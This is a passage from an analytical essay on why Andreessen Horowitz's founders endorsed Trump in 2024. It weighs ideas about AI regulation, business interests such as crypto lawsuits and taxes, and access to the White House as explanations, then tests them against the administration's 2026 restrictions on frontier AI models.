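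The accord is an awkward result for both sides of the 2023 argument. Amodei had wanted a law covering every American company at the frontier but got a promise from six of them. For the investors, six of the world's richest companies had agreed on standards with the president, which looks more like Andreessen's "government-blessed" vendors than anything in SB 53 does. But companies don't have to sign the accord to enter the market, so a startup loses nothing by staying out unless customers or federal agencies begin to require a signature. The accord's name also marks a change, since it echoes the title of the Bostrom book that Andreessen had mocked.

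Trump had said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Unlike Sacks, who had come to the White House from venture capital, Clayton had spent more than three years regulating Wall Street as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

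## Why the investors moved right: ideas, business interests or access

Marc Andreessen backed Bill Clinton in 1996, then Al Gore, John Kerry, Barack Obama and, after "a brief detour to Mitt Romney", Hillary Clinton. He listed these choices in an interview at the Hoover Institution in January 2025, when he was spending half his working time at Mar-a-Lago advising Donald Trump. The ideas in his essays against AI safety rules, which appeared the year before he endorsed Trump, may have moved him and other investors to the right. Business interests and a lack of access to the president may also have played a part. In those same years, the Biden administration was suing one of his firm's most successful companies and proposing to tax the paper gains of people as rich as he is, and Biden would not meet him.

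### The endorsement of July 2024

Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced their support for Trump on their firm's podcast on 16 July 2024, three days after a gunman wounded him at a rally. In *Trump Vs. Biden*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the candidates' policies on crypto, AI and tax by their effect on startups. On the same day, Chapman and Allison (2024) reported in *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* that both men planned to give Trump's campaign a significant amount. According to DL News, Horowitz said that the future of "our business", of technology and of America was at stake.

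Andreessen called Biden's plan to tax unrealised capital gains at 25% a year "the final straw" in his decision to back Trump, according to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024). He argued that nobody would start a company under such a tax "instead of going to work for Google", SiliconANGLE (2024) reports. That poorly describes most founders' choices, because very few of them would have been rich enough to owe the tax. Biden had proposed a version of it as early as March 2022, and Congress had shown little interest. The better reason to worry about it in 2024 was that many of Trump's 2017 tax cuts would expire at the end of 2025, so whoever won the election would soon be negotiating a large tax bill.

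Crypto was a more immediate problem. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Coinbase on 6 June 2023, the same day Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*. On 31 May 2024 Biden vetoed a resolution that would have cancelled the SEC's guidance on how banks account for the crypto they hold for customers. Trump, who had once said that Bitcoin seemed like a scam, was by then courting the industry's donors.

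The founders also complained about antitrust policy, which affects how easily a venture firm can sell its companies. a16z had invested in the design software company Figma, which Adobe agreed to buy for $20 billion in 2022. The companies dropped the deal in December 2023 because regulators objected, though mainly in Britain and the European Union rather than the United States. Figma later listed its shares at a valuation close to Adobe's offer, so the delay probably cost its investors less than they had feared. Antitrust was a weak reason to prefer Trump, because his first administration had sued Google and Facebook and his new running mate had praised Biden's antitrust chief, Lina Khan.

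These motives were not secret. A *Verge* essay reposted by Bored Reading notes that Andreessen conceded on the podcast that most voters would consider the issues "subsidiary". Its writer concluded that he and Ben Horowitz were trading other people's liberties for crypto, AI and a tax policy they preferred. Tech Policy Press gave a simpler business explanation, that a16z is an investment portfolio and its partners want light rules for whatever they have invested in.

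### A quarrel older than the essays

When Robinson, the Hoover interviewer, asked what had changed, Andreessen began with what he calls "the Deal", an unspoken bargain of the 1990s, rather than with tax or AI. A founder could build a company, get rich and give the money away, and in return the press admired him, the White House invited him and the government took his side in disputes abroad. He said the Deal began to break down in 2013, when young employees at social media companies started demanding rules on hate speech and misinformation. He was present at some of the first attempts to define those terms. By 2018 or 2019 he was wondering what was going on, and he found the four years after 2020 "completely insane".

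This is good evidence that ideas mattered, but the idea was censorship on social media, which had bothered him for a decade before he wrote about AI. He also gave this account after changing sides, and people tend to remember such changes as more gradual and principled than they were. He still voted for Hillary Clinton three years after the unravelling began, reasoning that "traditional awful is better than radical awful".

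The 2023 essays extended the older complaint about content moderation to AI. After the 2024 election, UnHerd quoted Marc Andreessen telling Bari Weiss that AI companies were "born woke" and that AI would be "the control layer for everything in the future". The second phrase is nearly the same as one in his June 2023 essay. Conservatives who were angry about content moderation could recognise their own complaint in this argument without knowing anything about language models.

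### What Andreessen says Biden's officials told him

On 26 November 2024, three weeks after Trump won, Andreessen gave Joe Rogan a more dramatic explanation. He said that meetings with Biden officials that spring were the most alarming he had ever attended. In his account, which Inside Analysis transcribes, the officials said that two or three companies would run AI under government control and "told us, don't even start startups". When Rogan asked what one does after a meeting like that, Andreessen replied, "You endorse Donald Trump" (Power Line, 2024).

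Andreessen repeated his account of meeting the Biden administration to Weiss, the founder of The Free Press, in December 2024. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he also described young officials as "radicalized" and "out for blood". He said the government would wrap the chosen companies in a "cocoon", but warned Weiss that he was paraphrasing. He gave the fullest version in January 2025 to the columnist Ross Douthat, in an interview excerpted at length in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*. He said that he and Horowitz had met "very senior people in the White House" in May 2024 and asked how anyone could ban open-source AI, since it is only maths and code. By his account, an official answered that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War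 and could do so again if necessary.

Horowitz had described the White House's position differently in July 2024, two months after the meetings. He said its officials thought they knew "that startups aren't going to be important" and that only a few companies would be able to field big models. That was a forecast, and a reasonable one in 2024 given the cost of training. In the later accounts, the officials refuse to allow startups to compete. Andreessen did not make the story up after the election, because Fortune (2024) reported that the founders were talking in July about a cartel and banned maths. But predicting that startups can't compete is very different from planning to forbid them, and his accounts don't clearly separate the two.

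Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, responded to a recording of Andreessen's account in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. He said that he had met Andreessen once, and that Andreessen had raised concerns about startups and competition. He did not directly deny that anyone had made the remarks, and he may not have been at the meeting in question. He pointed to the administration's record, and said that the cost of building the best models would push the industry towards big companies and that the administration had tried to resist this. Klein suggested that Andreessen had run into a view common among people worried about safety, that the government would one day have to regulate the most powerful models and could not let just anyone download them. If so, an official might have said something close to what Andreessen remembers, but about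 a few future systems rather than startups in general.

Sam Altman also disputed the account, though he had an obvious reason to, since his company would presumably have been among the chosen two or three. According to TechCrunch, he said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had never heard of such a plan.

The documents fit Buchanan's account better than Andreessen's. Biden's 2023 order had a long section on competition, and its one firm demand on developers was that the largest ones share their safety test results. Buchanan says the companies did not know this was coming and weren't all pleased, which would be strange if they had asked for a cartel. At the end of July 2024, about ten weeks after officials supposedly said the days of releasing code on the internet were over, the Commerce Department reported that it did not yet have enough evidence to restrict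 open models. That month Khan publicly praised such models as a help to startups. Andreessen could reply that officials were saving the harsher policy for a second term, and the report did recommend that the government keep watching for new dangers. A second-term plan would leave few public traces, so the record makes his version unlikely but doesn't refute it.

In July 2023, ten months before the meetings, Andreessen said on a podcast that big companies "basically want a government-protected cartel", as Fortune (2023) reported. That month he also told Rogan that the American government hated the technology companies and wanted to damage them, though he found that the same officials talked quite differently once someone mentioned China, according to Fortune (2023). The meetings therefore cannot have given him the idea of a cartel, but they may have confirmed it. Someone who already expects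 a cartel is likely to take a remark about how few companies can afford the computing as a sign of one.

### Unreturned calls

Mike Masnick, the technology writer who had criticised the 2023 manifesto, thinks policy was never the real complaint. In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, published in June 2026, he points to the parts of the endorsement podcast where the founders discuss who would meet with them. "We have not met with President Biden," Horowitz said. "We attempted and failed." They had also asked at least six times to meet Gary Gensler, the head of the SEC, and had enlisted a man who used to share an office with him at MIT.

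Trump, by contrast, had given Andreessen and Horowitz a three-hour dinner at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey, about ten days earlier. Horowitz said that they had got to know the family, and that Ivanka Trump and her children had recently been at his house. At dinner they had discussed the Republican platform's promise on AI, and Masnick believes they were delighted that Trump had rewritten part of the platform for them. The AI passage doesn't prove this, because Trump had already promised the previous December to repeal Biden's order, and Andreessen said that they had "confirmed" the promise.

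Masnick's best evidence comes from Jason Calacanis, an investor who co-hosts a podcast with David Sacks. The journalist Tim Miller asked him why investors were so angry with Biden, who had not even raised their taxes. "Because Biden didn't return their calls," said Calacanis. He explained that business people would rather bend the knee to a president who makes deals than be ignored by one who doesn't. Calacanis doesn't work for a16z and said he was describing Silicon Valley's view, not his own, so his account is closer to informed gossip than testimony. But it resembles Andreessen's description of the Deal, in which the invitations were a large part of the reward.

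This explanation has two problems. First, the founders were hardly shut out, since they had met Biden's chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary, and Andreessen had been to Chuck Schumer's AI forum. Second, they wanted to see Gensler because his agency was suing a company they had invested in, which may also be why he kept his distance. They valued access mostly as a way to change policy, so this explanation is partly the business one.

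Horowitz's behaviour that autumn is the best evidence that personal relations mattered separately from ideas and business interests. Kamala Harris had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate after he left the race on 21 July. In October Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife would make a significant donation to groups supporting her, because they had been friends with her for more than ten years. He said that her campaign had not yet set out its technology policy and that the firm's own position was unchanged.

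### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Biden first proposes a minimum tax that counts unrealised gains |
| 6 June 2023 | Andreessen publishes *Why AI Will Save the World*; the SEC sues Coinbase |
| 16 October 2023 | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* |
| December 2023 | Horowitz says the firm will fund candidates; the crypto group Fairshake announces $78 million from a16z, Coinbase and others |
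| May 2024 | The founders meet senior White House officials |
| Early July 2024 | Dinner with Trump; *The Little Tech Agenda* |
| 13 July 2024 | Attempt on Trump's life; Elon Musk endorses him |
| 16 July 2024 | The founders endorse Trump |
| October 2024 | Horowitz promises money to support Harris |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | Andreessen tells Rogan, Weiss and Douthat about the May meetings |

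The investors' first political money went to crypto, through a group that supported candidates of both parties. If the AI essays had moved the investors right, we would expect that money to have gone towards AI. In January 2024 Andreessen was still willing to discuss "the best and worst parts" of Biden's AI order, according to the programme notes for *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler. This suggests that he had not yet decided the administration was an enemy.

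The business explanation fits the start of the investors' political involvement well, since their political spending followed the lawsuits by a few months. Andreessen likewise told Douthat that the firm had hoped the attack on crypto would pass, and got involved in politics only when officials "threatened to do the same thing to A.I." The business explanation accounts less well for why the founders settled on Trump in July, because the tax and the crypto cases were not new by then.

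The access explanation fits July best. The founders failed to get a meeting with Biden, dined with Trump, and endorsed him within a fortnight. But the timing proves little, because so much else happened in those weeks. Biden had done badly in a televised debate on 27 June, Trump was the favourite, and surviving the assassination attempt had made him a hero to many people. Investors try to back winners early, and that could have influenced the endorsement even if none of the three explanations is true.

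Andreessen has also given different accounts of what decided him. In July 2024 he said the tax was the final straw, and in November he said it was the meeting. The earlier answer deserves more weight because it was closer to the event and less flattering, since worrying about a tax bill sounds less noble than resisting tyranny.

### When Trump restricted AI

Events in 2026 tested these explanations. The administration became alarmed after Anthropic built Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. The Information reported that fears about such models had "upended" Trump's agenda. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that the accelerationists in the White House were losing influence. In June, Trump signed an order that set up nominally voluntary testing of new models before release. But according to Masnick, the government then made Anthropic switch off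 its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. Evans (2026), in *28 June 2026*, reports that officials later let Anthropic supply only about 100 named American companies and agencies. Evans, an independent technology analyst who once worked at a16z, called it "a mess" and remarked on the people in technology who had urged others to vote for Trump because of AI.

Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI action plan, thought the order amounted to a licensing system in which nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. That is much closer to what Andreessen says Biden's staff planned than anything Biden did. Masnick looked for a sign that Andreessen and Horowitz regretted their choice and found none. He concludes that they had only ever wanted access and calls the outcome "corporatist fascism", but a list of phone calls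 is not enough evidence for that.

The silence casts doubt on the idea that the investors acted only on principle, but it could have other explanations. People with access to the White House tend to complain in private, and Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) had reported in February that the firm was regularly the first outsider officials called about AI. The restrictions also applied to the closed models of Anthropic and OpenAI, while the testing scheme, as Techdirt noted, would reportedly exempt open models, which a16z had fought hardest to protect. Horowitz had said in 2024 that if things happened that needed regulation, "then we should regulate them", and he might think Mythos was one of them.

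Trump had meanwhile given the investors most of the other things they wanted. His SEC had dropped the Coinbase case, and a tax on unrealised gains was no longer a prospect. So the test is evidence against the view that AI policy came first for them, but it can't show whether business interests or access kept them loyal, since either would have.

### Cause, justification and recruitment

The claim that the 2023 rhetoric caused Andreessen's move is the hardest to support. The censorship complaint is at least ten years older than the essays, the lawsuits came at the same time as the first of them, and he cited tax when he first explained the move. Other people's choices also weaken the claim. Musk signed the letter asking for a pause in AI development and supported California's SB 1047, but endorsed Trump three days before Andreessen did. Bill Gurley, who made the capture argument as forcefully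 as anyone, does not seem to have endorsed Trump. Yann LeCun, who accused the AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, was a vocal opponent of Trump, though he is a scientist, not an investor.

People who shared most of Andreessen's views on AI voted for both parties. In late July 2024 a Fortune headline described Silicon Valley as "at war with itself". Hundreds of venture capitalists signed a pledge to support Harris, including Vinod Khosla, who thought fears of extinction from AI were overblown, and Ron Conway, who later gave to Leading the Future.

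The rhetoric did much more to justify the move than to cause it. Fast Company's *How Biden’s AI policies pushed some Silicon Valley bigwigs toward Trump* took the AI complaint seriously as a motive, but doubted that the shift to the right was as wide as the press had suggested. Few people sympathise with someone whose main worry is a tax on fortunes above $100 million, and crypto had a bad reputation after FTX collapsed. A cartel of large companies that silences its critics made a better enemy, and the essays had described one a year earlier. Andreessen may have believed everything he said, but he relied on the cartel story more as his audience widened. In July he stressed tax, crypto and AI policy to his own firm's listeners, and he later told the cartel story to Rogan, Weiss and Douthat.

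Recruitment is harder to measure. The day after the endorsement, Sacks posted a list of technology figures who supported Trump and added, "Come on in, the water's warm." Several of them, such as Peter Thiel and Palmer Luckey, had backed Trump in 2016, and others, such as the Winklevoss twins, had made their fortunes in crypto. Sacks was reassuring people that the choice was now respectable, and he made no argument about AI. Andreessen's example probably helped with that reassurance, because he had supported Democrats for most of his career. It did not persuade everyone who knew him well. In June 2026 John O'Farrell, a former general partner at a16z, published a *New York Times* essay headlined *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*.

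The story of the May meetings found its largest audience among conservatives who were not investors. It came too late to affect the election, but within days Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* called it a "bombshell" and described a plan to control AI through "regulatory capture", a phrase few of its readers would have seen applied to AI two years earlier. During Trump's dispute with Anthropic over military use in early 2026, MRC Free Speech America (2026) repeated the story and Sacks vouched for it, so a warning about officials who wanted to dictate to AI companies was now used to support a president who was dictating to one.
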